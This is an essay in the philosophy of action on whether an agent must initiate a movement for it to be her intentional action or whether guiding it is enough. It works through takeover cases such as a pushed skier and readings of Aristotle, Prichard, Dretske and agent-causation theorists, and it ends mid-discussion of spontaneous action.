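# Must an agent start its own actions, or is guiding them enough?

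## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to one. Much of it concerns control, which an agent can have at the beginning of a movement or during its course. A woman who gets up and walks to a door has both kinds of control, because she starts the movement herself and then guides it, stepping round a chair and slowing down as she reaches for the handle. Suppose the same woman is standing on skis at the top of a slope when somebody bumps into her from behind. She slides off without meaning to, but after a second or two she regains her balance, decides that she may as well go down, and steers where she wants to go. The question is whether she skis down the hill intentionally, even though she did not start the descent.

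Many philosophers hold that an action is something its agent starts. They usually trace the idea to Aristotle, who wrote of *self-movement*, movement whose source is in the thing that moves. But Harry Frankfurt held that guidance is what makes a movement an action, and Kieran Setiya has argued that guiding a movement can be enough for action even if the agent did not start it.

The pushed skier is the model of a *takeover case*, in which something other than the agent starts a movement and the agent then begins to guide it. The dispute is about whether her movement down the slope is her action once she takes control. Nobody needs to claim that the first few metres, while she was flailing, were her action.

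### The basic terms

An *intentional action* is something a person does on purpose under at least one description of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Markus Schlosser gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, this is a single event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". Similarly, the skier may be getting to the bottom intentionally although she did not leave the top intentionally. *Intentional agency* is the capacity to act intentionally, or the exercise of that capacity, and is much narrower than agency in the loose sense in which acid acts on metal.

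An agent *initiates* a movement or process when she makes it begin. A cause inside her is not enough. For example, when a cramp makes a sleeper's leg kick, the cause is in her own muscle, but she has not initiated the kick.

*Guidance* is control over the course of a movement or process while it is under way, including readiness to correct or stop it. An agent can therefore guide a movement for some time without doing anything to it. On an easy, straight stretch, the skier may let her skis run, prepared to shift her weight if an edge catches. This is *standby guidance*, in which the agent is ready and able to intervene but does not need to. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls guidance a passive form of control and wants such a notion because a definition of action in terms of control would be circular if control were always a further thing that we do.

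It also matters which movement the agent guides. Someone whose left arm is paralysed can push it along a path with her right. She starts the left arm's movement and guides it to the end, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) treats only the moving of the right arm as a genuine action, and the left arm's movement as an effect of it. The skier's descent is a little like the left arm's movement, because gravity carries her down and she directly controls only how she leans and where she presses. So a defender of initiation can ask whether the skier's action is the descent or only the leaning, which she did start.

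### The standard theory and Davidson's climber

On the *standard theory*, an action is intentional when the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. In Davidson's original 1963 version, these states are a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, give the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also have wanted a cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, and either desire would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's view, the haircut is Larry's reason because that desire, together with the matching belief, caused him to go. Most later versions add an intention between the desire and the movement.

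Davidson himself pointed out that the words "in the right way" matter. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and he lets go of the rope. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused his hands to loosen, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental state causes the matching movement, but not in the way needed for an intentional action.

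In a milder kind of deviance, the agent does act and only the result is a fluke. Roderick Chisholm's example is a nephew who sets out by car to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The usual answer is that the death did not come about as the nephew had planned. That answer helps less with the climber, who performs no action at all, and there is no agreed solution to his case. Some philosophers require that the mental state be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. An intentional release would have gone differently if the rope had been sticky, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would have opened in the same way regardless. Frankfurt complained that such theories are about what precedes a movement when they should be about what happens during it. His account gives a *sustaining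 cause*, one that operates throughout a process, a role that it does not give a mere trigger. Setiya's diagnosis is similar. He writes that in a basic intentional action the agent's desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object", and in the climber's case this guidance is absent.

The climber's case shows that a suitable mental state can set off a movement without that movement being an action. This is evidence that guidance matters, but not that initiation doesn't. A defender of initiation can accept the case and add that the climber did not start the loosening of his grip either, since his nervousness did. The case is equally compatible with the view that an agent must both start and guide an action.

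Someone who accepts the standard theory, that mental states cause actions, can take either side about the skier. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Schlosser observes that a causal process may first start an action and then guide its execution, and he lists several standard theorists who have offered causal accounts of guidance.

### Four combinations

Starting and guiding can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of case.

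| | The agent guides it | The agent does not guide it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent starts it** | Walking to a door | A bowling ball's roll, once it has left her hand |
| **The agent does not start it** | Breathing that she notices and then slows; the pushed skier's descent after she takes over | Slipping on ice |

Nobody disputes that the walk is an action and that the slip is not. The bowling ball is a harder case. The player cannot affect the roll once she lets go, yet if the pins fall as she meant them to, most people would say that she knocked them down intentionally. One may reply that her action ended when she released the ball, and that she guided it until then. Ferrero (2008), in *Action*, gives the bodily example of falling asleep. People do this "intentionally" only in the sense that they bring about conditions, for instance by taking a pill, in which sleep then comes over them.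 They start the process but do not guide it.

The combination that matters most here is guiding a process without starting it, which covers a range of cases. At one end are sneezes and coughs, which, as Ferrero notes, people have some power to delay or suppress but do not normally start at will. A person can hold back a sneeze on purpose, but the eventual sneeze is still not something they do on purpose, so being able to interfere with a process does not make it one's action. The skier has much more control, since she chooses where the movement will end, adjusts its whole course accordingly, and could stop if she liked. Anyone who thinks guidance can be enough needs to explain how much guidance, and what kind, separates her from the person with the sneeze.

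### Three ways of requiring initiation

Someone who holds that an action requires initiation could mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

On the *movement reading*, the agent must have started this particular movement. This is the plain sense of the *initiation requirement*, the claim that something is an agent's intentional action only if the agent initiated it. The case of the skier directly challenges the requirement, read this way, because someone else's shoulder set her moving.

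On the *same-state reading*, the mental state that makes the action intentional must also start it. Suppose a man begins to pace his kitchen out of restlessness, and after a minute decides to keep going to test a sore ankle. He started the pacing, but the intention to test his ankle came later, so it cannot have set the pacing off. If he is now pacing intentionally because of that later intention, the case is a counterexample to the same-state reading but not to the movement reading. The older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Alfred Mele's proposed explanation of direct control over one's own movements, on which the intention guiding an action must both trigger and sustain it. The intention to test the ankle comes too late to meet that condition for the pacing as a whole, though it might still meet it for the steps that follow.

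The *capacity reading* concerns agents more than actions. It requires an agent to be able to start some actions, though the agent need not have started this one. The skier meets this requirement because she can walk to the lift whenever she likes. A counterexample would have to be a being that steers but never starts anything. An example might be a creature that drifts on the current all its life and can only tilt a fin when food comes near. Anyone using this example would have to argue that the creature steers intentionally and that tilting a fin doesn't count as starting something.

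An argument can therefore refute one of these readings without refuting another. If the skier goes down the hill intentionally, her case refutes the movement reading. It also refutes the same-state reading, because an intention she formed after the push cannot have started her sliding, but it does not refute the capacity reading. The man in the kitchen is a problem only for the same-state reading. A defender of initiation who accepts only the capacity reading concedes that people perform intentional actions they did not start, and keeps a view about which beings can perform them.

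### What follows from what

The *sufficiency of guidance* is the claim that the right kind of guidance can make something an intentional action without initiation. If it is true, an action can be intentional even if its agent did not initiate it, and the initiation requirement in its plain sense is false. This inference depends on there being cases in which an agent guides a movement without starting anything. Perhaps there are none, because every correction, such as each turn a skier makes, is itself a small start. In that case, guidance might always be enough for action, but initiation would still be present every time.

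If initiation is unnecessary, it does not follow that guidance is enough. Suppose the push leaves the skier dazed, and her trained reflexes keep her upright and take her round a tree. Something in her is guiding the descent, but few people would call it intentional. A philosopher could agree that the ordinary, clear-headed skier acts intentionally without having started her descent, but insist that this requires something more than guidance, such as her decision to carry on or her knowledge of what she is doing. Deliberate omissions raise the same possibility. Suppose a woman hears the doorbell and stays in her chair on purpose. If staying put is an intentional action (and philosophers disagree about whether omissions are actions at all), she may have performed one without initiating any movement, but it would take a further argument to show that guidance makes it intentional.

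For this reason, refuting the initiation requirement would not be enough to establish a theory of action based on guidance. Di Nucci, who wants such a theory, acknowledges that its defenders must argue that guidance can be sufficient for agency, not merely necessary.

### How the encyclopedia puts it

According to Schlosser's entry on agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that "agency involves the initiation of action by the agent". They disagree about what initiation is. Standard theorists explain it as causation by the agent's desires and beliefs or, in more recent versions, by her intentions. Their opponents think that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent, and that causation by mental states does not capture this power. Some of them appeal to *agent-causation*, which is causation by the agent as such and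 does not reduce to causation by events or states in her. Others appeal to uncaused acts of will. Agreement across this divide is impressive, but it may be thin, because the two sides may not mean the same thing when they say that the agent starts her action. Ferrero likewise calls it uncontroversial that an action "originates in its agent", and he explains this as direct control over the action's inception and execution. This explanation fits the walk to the door but not the skier, who controls only the execution.

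In a note to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Schlosser says it is unclear whether every instance of agency involves initiation. He cites Setiya's 2007 argument that guidance without initiation can be sufficient for intentional agency. He adds that no one denies that agency can, and often does, involve initiation. Setiya thus disputes a claim about every instance of agency, and the capacity reading could be true even if he is right. Schlosser also reports Frankfurt's criticism that the standard theory fails to account for the agent's guidance while the action is going on, but he does not cite Frankfurt in the notes as a second dissenter about initiation.

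## Aristotle on movement whose origin is in the agent

Aristotle wrote about the source of an agent's movements in his ethics, to work out which acts deserve praise and blame, and in his natural science, to explain how animals move from place to place. In both he relies on the Greek word *archē*, which translators render as "origin", "starting-point" or "moving principle". Philosophers who credit him with the initiation requirement take the word to mean a beginning. But *archē* is also an ordinary Greek word for rule or office, and a person can rule something he did not start.

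### The test for voluntary action

In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.1, Aristotle derives his test for voluntary action from two excuses, force and ignorance. An act is forced when its origin is outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when he is carried somewhere by the wind or by people who have him in their power. An act is voluntary when its origin is in the agent and he knows the particular circumstances, including whom he is acting on, with what instrument and to what end. Someone who kills a patient with a drink meant to save him has moved his own arm but did not know what he was doing. If he regrets it, he killed the patient involuntarily.

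The case of a ship in a storm is harder. Nobody throws cargo overboard for its own sake, but any sensible person will do so to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed and says that they are more like voluntary ones. The storm gives the man a reason to throw the cargo, but the origin of the movement of his limbs is in him, and where the origin is in a man, it is in his power to act or not. Aristotle adds that we should apply the words "voluntary" and "involuntary" with reference to the moment of action.

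Aristotle responds similarly to the claim that pleasant and noble objects force us from outside. If they did, every act would be forced, since people do everything for the sake of such objects. He thinks it absurd to hold the objects responsible rather than oneself for being so easily caught by them.

Aristotle counts a movement as forced when its origin is outside the agent and the agent contributes nothing to it. The man carried by the wind meets both conditions, and so does the pushed skier of the previous section for the first few metres. Once she is steering, the origin of her slide is still another person's push, but she is contributing a good deal. Her descent is therefore no longer forced in Aristotle's sense, though it isn't clearly voluntary in his sense either. He does not discuss a case of this kind in the chapter.

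Voluntary action is also a broader category than intentional action. According to Aristotle, children, animals and people acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily, but not from *choice*, by which he means a desire that results from deliberation. Alanen (2022), in *Aristotle on Action and Agency*, leaves open whether Aristotle's notion of voluntary action corresponds to the modern notion of intentional action. The difference in breadth does little to weaken the view that agents must start their own actions, because if every intentional action is voluntary, intentional action requires whatever voluntary action requires.

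### From the object of desire to the moving limb

In his scientific works, Aristotle explains what it is for the origin of movement to be in an animal. He uses "soul" to mean the capacities that make a body alive, such as nutrition, perception and thought, and in *De Anima* III.9 he asks which of them moves an animal from place to place. Nutrition cannot be responsible, since plants take in food and stay where they are. Perception is not enough, because some animals perceive but stay in one place all their lives. Thought alone is not enough either, since a weak-willed man may judge that he ought to avoid something and pursue it anyway. The same is true of desire, because self-controlled people have desires but follow their judgement instead.

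In *De Anima* III.10, Aristotle concludes that desire and thought together produce movement, and here he counts perception and imagination as kinds of thought. The object of desire comes first. It moves the animal without itself moving, because the animal thinks of it or imagines it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), Klaus Corcilius reconstructs the process in three stages. Suppose a thirsty animal comes to a stream.

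1. The animal perceives the water as something to drink. Perceiving is an activity of the soul, and Aristotle holds that the soul does not itself undergo change, so he counts this stage as an *unmoved mover*.
2. The perception brings on an active desire. Desire has a bodily side, a heating when the object is pleasant and a chilling when it is painful. The change of temperature expands or contracts the *connate pneuma*, a gaseous stuff around the heart, and this turns the change into mechanical force on the tendons and joints. Desire is a *moved mover*, since perception sets it going and it sets the body going.
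3. The animal walks to the water.

*De Motu Animalium* compares the onset of movement to drawing a conclusion from two premises, an analogy that later writers call the practical syllogism. In one premise the animal desires something as good, and in the other it recognises that the thing is available here and now. The conclusion is the action itself. A desire leads to movement only if the animal takes its object to be within its power, so merely wishing for something is not enough.

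Corcilius describes the practical syllogism as a law-like account of what triggers an episode of self-movement, and Aristotle likens the bodily chain to automatic puppets, whose mechanism runs through once something has set it off. But Aristotle also compares the soul to the part of a hinge that stays still while the other part turns. The soul, which he locates in the heart, gives the limbs a fixed point to push against, and that point must stay fixed for as long as they push. In this respect the soul resembles a sustaining cause more than a trigger.

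Chapter 11 of *De Motu* adds a contrast with involuntary movements, such as a pounding heart or an erection. A sight or a thought can bring these on even against the person's wishes. In such cases, Aristotle says, the motion merely passes through the centre of the body "as if from an origin". The soul acts as a real origin only when the animal comes to desire what it perceives or thinks of. In both cases something may have struck the senses first, so voluntary and involuntary movements cannot be distinguished by what came first in time.

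### Do animals really start moving by themselves?

Aristotle argues in *Physics* VIII that there has always been motion and always will be. In chapter 2 he considers an opponent who says that an animal can be still and then get up and walk, although nothing outside has pushed it. If motion can begin like this in an animal, the opponent asks, why could it not have begun like this in the universe? Coren (2019), in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, notes that Aristotle regards this objection as the greatest difficulty for his view.

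Aristotle answers that no animal is ever completely still. Some part of its body is always moving, and its surroundings may cause that motion. Some of these motions set off the intellect or the appetite, which then moves the whole animal. For example, a sleeping animal perceives nothing, but some motion in it wakes it. In chapter 6 he mentions growth, shrinkage and breathing, which go on while an animal is at rest and are not its own doing. He adds that digesting food puts an animal to sleep, and that it wakes and moves when the food has spread through its body. He concludes that even locomotion, the one movement that animals give themselves, does not strictly originate with them.

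This is hard to reconcile with an example in chapter 5 that modern defenders of agent-causation like to quote. A stick moves a stone, a hand moves the stick, and a man moves the hand. The man, Aristotle says, does not cause motion by being moved. But if food stirs the man's appetite and his appetite moves him, the series of movers seems to continue past the man to the food.

One reply draws on chapter 4, where Aristotle compares animals to ships. In both, he says, what causes the motion seems to be separate from what undergoes it, and the whole moves itself only in that sense. He thinks nothing can move itself without this division. So the claim that an animal moves itself requires the part that does the moving to be inside the animal, but it does not require that nothing has ever acted on that part.

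David Furley replies in "Self-Movers" (1978) that an outside object moves an animal only as something the animal perceives and desires. A hard enough shove will move a horse, a cat or a sack of grain, but a pile of hay will attract only the horse, and only if the horse notices it and is hungry. The hay is therefore not an external mover in the way the wind is. Corcilius takes a similar view of *De Anima*. He says that, strictly speaking, the first mover is the animal's awareness of the object, not the object itself. The point also supports what Aristotle says in the *Ethics* about pleasant objects, since they attract a person only through his own desires.

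Furley's reply succeeds against the claim that objects of desire compel us, but the difficulty in the *Physics* is wider. Digestion wakes the sleeper even though he neither perceives nor wants it. Even in the hay example, something outside the horse causes it to see the hay, and on Corcilius's reading, that sight is enough to make the horse move if it has the right desire. The animal is therefore still prompted to move, though the prompting works through its own capacities.

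A more promising reply accepts the dependence and denies that it matters. Coren contrasts a rag drifting down a creek with ducks that resist the current and fly off to a spot of their own. A duck depends on its breathing and digestion, and on water or air to push against, and it controls hardly any of this. On Coren's account of Aristotle, it still moves itself because it goes where its perception and desire direct it. This fits chapter 2, where Aristotle says both that the animal originates its locomotion and that its surroundings set changes going in it. He can say both only if an origin need not be the first cause in a chain. But Coren's ducks swim against the current, so the example doesn't settle what Aristotle would say about a duck that lets the creek carry it and steers with one foot.

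### A first event or a controlling principle

In *Metaphysics* V.1 Aristotle lists the senses of *archē* (origin). One is the source from which a change first comes, as a child comes from its parents or a fight from an insult. Another is the person whose decision makes things move and change, such as a ruler or magistrate. He applies both senses to agents. The first appears in *Ethics* III.5, where he calls a man the begetter of his actions as of his children, and a father begins a child's life without controlling what it later does. The second appears in III.3, where he says that a person stops deliberating once he has traced the origin back to himself and to the ruling part of himself. Aristotle compares this to Homer's kings announcing their decisions to the people. *De Motu* 10 compares the animal to a well-governed city, in which officials do their jobs from habit and the king need not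 be at every post.

Images like these can only suggest a reading. Three other passages bear more directly on whether an agent's control has to include the beginning.

In *Physics* VIII.4 Aristotle denies that fire moves itself when it rises. If it did, he argues, it could also stop itself, just as an animal that can make itself walk can make itself not walk. This is close to the modern notion of guidance, because it treats the ability to halt a movement as a mark of whatever moves itself. But Aristotle infers the power to stop from the power to start. He doesn't consider a creature that can stop its movements but not start them, so someone who thinks agents must start their own actions can accept this argument.

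The passage on staying put, at *De Motu* 701a7–16, is more awkward for such a defender. A man thinks that no man should walk now and that he is a man, and he immediately stays where he is. Corcilius takes this as an example of self-motion. If the man was already standing still, no bodily movement begins, so an origin cannot always be the start of a movement. This agrees with *Physics* II.3, where Aristotle defines what later writers call the *efficient cause* as the first origin of change or of rest. One might fairly answer that the man still begins something when he draws the conclusion, namely staying put on purpose. But then he begins it by taking charge of a condition he is already in, and the skier does much the same when she regains her balance and decides to go on down.

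In *Ethics* III.5, Aristotle says that we are masters of our actions "from the beginning right to the end", provided that we know the particular facts. He is contrasting actions with states of character, such as being unjust or self-indulgent, which develop gradually, as illnesses do. The remark is therefore not an endorsement of guidance, though it looks like one out of context. We control only the beginning of these states, he says, but they are still voluntary, because it was in our power to act in this way or not. Similarly, a man who has let go of a stone cannot get it back, yet throwing it was in his power, since the origin was in him. So Aristotle accepts that control at the beginning alone can make something voluntary, but he never says the same in these chapters of control over the later course alone. This asymmetry is probably the best textual evidence that a defender of initiation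 has.

Aristotle comes closest to supporting the view that guiding is enough with his example of a helmsman in *Physics* II.3. He says that we hold a helmsman's absence responsible for a shipwreck, since his presence would have kept the ship safe. Aristotle therefore treats the helmsman as a cause, although the wind drives the ship and the helmsman steers it. But the helmsman in this example causes the ship's safety, and Aristotle does not say that he is the origin of its voyage.

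### Desire, or the agent, as the efficient cause

Interpreters also disagree about what the origin inside the agent is. Most say it is a desire or decision, which makes Aristotle an early proponent of the standard theory. Davidson read him this way. In a passage that Alanen quotes and questions, Davidson says that for Aristotle appetite "initiates the causal chain" and thought then determines the means. This reading has strong support in *Ethics* VI.2, where Aristotle calls decision the origin of action and explains that he means the source of the movement, not its goal.

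Bryan Reece, in *Aristotle's Four Causes of Action* (2019), argues that this reading overlooks how Aristotle usually explains natural changes. Aristotle looks for four causes: what undergoes the change, what makes it the kind of change it is, what brings it about, and what it is for. He explains sleep, breathing and the generation of animals this way, and since he regards action as a natural change, one would expect him to explain it the same way. On Reece's account, the body undergoes the change, and the agent's goal is what the change is for. Her active desire or decision is the *formal cause*, which makes the action the action it is. The agent herself, as a self-mover in activity, brings it about. In a shorter piece, *Aristotle and Powers Theories of Action*, Reece puts this last point in terms of powers: the agent is the efficient cause of her action when she actualises one of her rational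 powers.

Reece has to explain why Aristotle nonetheless calls decision an efficient cause, and he does so by comparing it to the art of building. Aristotle sometimes says that this art causes the house. Strictly, the builder causes it, but we have to mention her art to say precisely what about her makes her the cause. She builds as a builder, not as someone who happens to be musical. Desire, according to Reece, is a cause of action in the same loose sense. During the action, it also gives the agent a standard by which to check and adjust her performance. The builder can compare what she has built with what she wanted to build, see that she is nearly finished, and carry on.

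Reece also uses this to sketch an answer to deviant causal chains in a footnote. He says that an intention cannot structure a movement by accident, even though a movement can match an intention by accident. In Davidson's example, the climber's wish triggered the loosening of his grip but did not structure it.

Aristotle's texts give each reading some support. The passage in *Ethics* VI.2 that calls decision an origin ends by saying that a human being is an origin of this sort, and Reece cites other places where Aristotle names the agent as the source of the action. The physiology of *De Motu* is harder for Reece to explain, since a desire that heats the body and expands the pneuma seems to bring movement about. Reece reports a third view, Ursula Coope's, on which something counts as my action if and only if it is an exercise of one of my causal powers, though she agrees with the standard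 reading that desires and decisions bring actions about. The standard reading seems stronger on how a movement starts, but Reece's better explains what desire does afterwards.

The choice between these interpretations affects the same-state reading of the initiation requirement, which says that the mental state that makes an action intentional must also start it. On the standard interpretation, Aristotle can be taken to hold something like this, since the desire that explains the animal's walk also starts the walk. On Reece's interpretation, the agent starts the action, and her desire makes it the action it is by structuring its course.

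Reece goes further, holding that whenever an intention structures a set of movements in this way, the agent is their efficient cause. He does not discuss takeover cases, but his claim implies that if the skier's decision to go on down structures the rest of her descent, she is the efficient cause of that part, although she did not set herself sliding. To avoid this result, someone would have to say that her decision structures only her leaning and turning.

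### How much support the initiation requirement gets

Aristotle clearly supports the capacity reading, on which an agent must be able to start some actions. He introduces self-movers as things that can start themselves moving as well as stop, and his theory of animal movement is about how they do it. He supports the movement reading, on which the agent must have started the particular movement in question, less strongly. In his ordinary examples, the person who controls a movement has also started it, so he does not need to ask whether starting or controlling matters. When he does separate the two, in discussing the stone and states of character, he asks only whether starting something without later control over it is enough.

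Aristotle also sets a weaker condition for originating a movement than some later philosophers do. An animal still counts as the origin of its walk even though its surroundings may have stirred its appetite. So a defender of initiation who cites Aristotle cannot also insist that the agent start its actions unprompted.

Whether the skier's movement counts as voluntary for Aristotle depends largely on how we describe it. If it is a single slide from the top of the slope to the bottom, it fails his test, read literally, because its origin was outside her. If we follow his advice about the cargo and consider what she is doing at the moment she does it, the origin of her limbs' movement is in her, and she could stop if she chose. Aristotle gave that advice about acts done under pressure, and nothing in III.1 shows that he would have extended it to a movement someone else began.

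## The view that an action must be started by its agent

Michael Brent (2017), in *Agent causation as a solution to the problem of action*, compares a person who slips and falls with one who walks to a café because she wants a pastry, and asks what separates the movements that people make happen from those that merely happen to them. According to the initiation requirement, the difference is that the walker started her movement and the person who fell did not.

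This answer also works for actions that are too quick to guide. Someone who snaps her fingers has no time to correct the snap once it has begun, yet she snaps them on purpose. Such cases suggest that starting a movement can be enough for action, even with almost no guidance, but they don't show that starting it is necessary. To show that, a defender of the requirement has to look at people who control movements they did not start.

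Suppose a crowd carries a woman out of a stadium while she takes quick steps to stay upright and edges towards the wall. It is natural to say that the crowd is carrying her out and that she is doing something about it. The defender can likewise clearly separate what the pushed skier does from the descent, which happens to her. Anyone who counts the descent itself as the skier's action has to say that one continuous slide began as something that merely happened to her and became her action partway down.

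The requirement also seems to explain why an action belongs to a particular person. In *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, McAdam (2007) lists as a platitude about intentional action that agents are responsible for what they do because some of its results trace directly back to them. If a man shoves a shopping trolley and it dents a car, we trace the dent back to the shove and stop there. But if a woman grabs the handle while the trolley is rolling and steers it into the car, most of the blame is hers. A defender of initiation will say that she started the steering, and an opponent will say that she had control when it mattered. Attribution therefore clearly supports the requirement only when the same person starts and controls the movement.

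### Cook Wilson and Prichard on originating

Two Oxford philosophers, John Cook Wilson and H. A. Prichard, plainly stated the view that to act is to originate something. In *Moral Obligation*, Prichard attributes the view to Cook Wilson and sets out the reasoning behind it before rejecting it.

According to Prichard, we should at first say that "to do something is to originate or to bring ..." some new state of affairs. We bring about some states directly, as when we turn our head, and others only by bringing about those. For example, a man cures his toothache by swallowing aspirin, or kills someone by pressing a switch that sets off a charge. In every action we must originate something directly, because otherwise we could not originate anything indirectly.

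This is a good argument that every action includes something the agent starts, but it does not show that she must start the movement we are asking about. The skier meets the argument's requirement by shifting her weight. Prichard also points out that we cannot directly start the turning of our head, since some change in the nerve cells must come first, and we know nothing about what that change is like. If so, an agent most directly starts something she could not describe and did not have in mind.

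According to Prichard, Cook Wilson held that an agent first desires to originate some change, then wills to originate it, and then originates it, and that this originating is the action. Prichard objects that an action must be an activity, and that causing something is not one. The sun causes the earth to move, and some activity of the sun may be responsible, but that activity does not consist in causing the movement. When a man moves his hand, the activity is *willing*, a mental activity that Prichard thinks we can recognise but cannot define. We call it "moving his hand" only because we think it made his hand move. A man who wills his hand to move without knowing that it is paralysed has therefore done the same sort of thing as a man whose hand moves.

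Prichard also argues that a person wills a change, such as a movement of the hand, and never an action. If acting is willing, then willing an action would be willing a willing, which would itself have to be the willing of a willing, and so on without end.

Prichard's claim that causing is never an activity is hard to accept. Pushing a door open seems to be both an activity and a way of causing the door to open, and his case of the sun does little to show otherwise. But if he is right, the history of a bodily movement does not determine whether anyone acted. On his account, the skier acts when she wills her weight to the left, regardless of who set her sliding or whether her legs respond. The account also implies that she is doing nothing at all when she lets the skis run on an easy stretch and wills no change. So although Prichard states the case for origination well, he does not support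 the movement reading of the requirement, on which the agent must have started the particular movement.

### Starting as causation by mental states

Supporters of the standard theory accept that agents start their actions and try to explain what starting an action consists in. In the earlier version, an agent starts a movement when her desire and a matching belief cause it. Schlosser's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this version to Davidson, Alvin Goldman and Fred Dretske. Myles Brand, John Bishop and Alfred Mele hold instead that the agent's intention causes the movement. One reason to prefer intentions is that a person can want a pastry and know where to get one, yet stay at her desk.

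But people also fail to act on their intentions. In *How Do We Ever Get Up?*, Keil finds that each proposed mental cause of action can occur without the action following, so none seems able to start it. Prichard discusses a man who wants to get out of a warm bath and doesn't move. He thinks the man needs either more desire or less aversion, and he repeats William James's observation that people sometimes suddenly find they have got up.

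Keil replies that nothing is missing, because a cause does not have to guarantee its effect. On a counterfactual account of causation, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The onset of a desire can meet that condition even if the same desire would have led to nothing on another morning. This seems right as far as it goes, since a spark can cause a fire even though most sparks don't.

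Dretske's version separates *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets the process off, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The thermostat does so because somebody wired it that way, and this is the structuring cause. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

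Dretske thinks that reasons are structuring causes of what people do. When a driver brakes at a red light, a brain state that occurs when the light is red makes her foot press the pedal. That state came to control her foot while she was learning to drive, because it indicated a red light. On Dretske's account, this is how the state came to represent the light and why it now moves her foot to the brake. A biological event still triggers the movement. Her behaviour is the whole process in which the inner state causes the movement, so by definition it begins inside her.

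Against Dretske's theory, Ludwig argues that we would still explain someone's actions by his reasons even if we became convinced that he had existed for exactly five minutes and so had no history of learning. Ludwig also argues that, on this theory, a state comes to represent a red light only once it has been recruited to move the foot, so the fact that it represents the light cannot explain how it came to move the foot. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a related and common criticism, that Dretske explains why a type of state produces a type of movement but not what a reason contributes on each occasion.

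Even if these objections succeed against Dretske's theory of reasons, his distinction between what starts a movement and what gives it its purpose is useful here. On the same-state reading of the initiation requirement, one mental state does both. The earlier belief-desire theory fits this reading closely, as does any theory on which an intention has to trigger the movement. Dretske's theory fits it only in part, because the inner state that represents the light starts the movement of the driver's foot, but the fact that it represents the light does not.

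All these accounts also support the movement reading if their supporters hold that the mental state must cause the movement to begin. The standard theory does not require this, since a cause can act on a movement that has already begun.

### Does this leave the agent out?

Critics of the standard theory argue that if a person's mental states start her movements, then *she* does not start them. In a passage Brent quotes, David Velleman writes that on this picture "the person serves merely as the arena for these events". Jennifer Hornsby goes further and denies that the picture contains an agent at all.

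Brent turns the complaint into an argument. When you act, you make your body move, but according to the standard theory, your mental events make it move. You don't cause those events, and you can't be identical with them because you are a persisting physical object. He concludes that if they cause your movements, you don't. Solving the problem of deviant causal chains, such as the nervous climber's, would not help, because even in a normal case the movement would come from events you didn't cause.

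McAdam imagines a reply from an "ardent causal theorist", who says that for an agent to move herself just is for her beliefs and desires to cause her movements in the right way. On this view, asking why that counts as her moving misunderstands the theory, like asking why the sudden stopping of the heart counts as a heart attack. McAdam thinks this dismisses the question too quickly, because we already have beliefs about what actions are like and can sensibly ask whether the causal account fits them.

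A better reply is that a person and her mental events can both cause the same action. When a stone breaks a window, both the stone and its striking the glass cause the break. The critic can fairly answer that a stone is not active, so the comparison doesn't show how a person could be. But this objection is weaker than the original one, because the critic now accepts that the person is among the causes and asks only what makes her contribution active.

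McAdam tries to answer that question with the example of a football team. A quarterback throws the ball, a receiver catches it and runs into the end zone, and the team scores. What the two players do counts as something the whole team does, because their positions exist to serve the team's ends. McAdam argues that desire is similarly the part of an animal whose function is to track what is good for the animal and set it in pursuit of that good, so when a desire causes a movement, the animal moves itself. Serving the whole cannot be enough to make what a part does the animal's own action, since the heart also serves the whole and nobody performs her heartbeats. McAdam's case therefore depends on the more specific job he gives desire, that of directing choice and action.

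Velleman tried to repair the standard theory by proposing that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the agent. Brent objects that this adds another mental event without solving the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele objects that a desire cannot be the agent, because an agent deliberates and decides, and a desire does neither. On his view, the agent is the human being who acts. If she acts half-heartedly or without noticing her motive, she takes part in her action defectively, and Mele suggests calling her a shrinking agent instead of a disappearing one.

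On balance, the objection does not refute the standard theory, because it assumes that if events in a person cause an action, she does not cause it herself. But it does show that "the agent started it" means more than "something inside her started it", and defenders of the standard theory have to explain the difference.

### Agent-causation and acts of will

Philosophers who reject the standard account of starting disagree about what should replace it. Timothy O'Connor appeals to agent-causation, on which the agent herself, as a lasting thing, causes what she does. Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann hold that actions come from *volitions*, which are uncaused acts of the will. They count a bodily movement as an action if a volition causes it in the right way. A volition needs no such cause to be an action, because it is an act by its own nature.

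Philosophers who hold this view often argue from spontaneous action. Suppose a man waiting for a bus lifts one finger from the railing. He wasn't bored or stiff, he had no plan to do it, and he did it for no reason. It still seems that he lifted the finger. If no desire, belief or intention caused the movement, his starting it cannot have consisted in one of them causing it.

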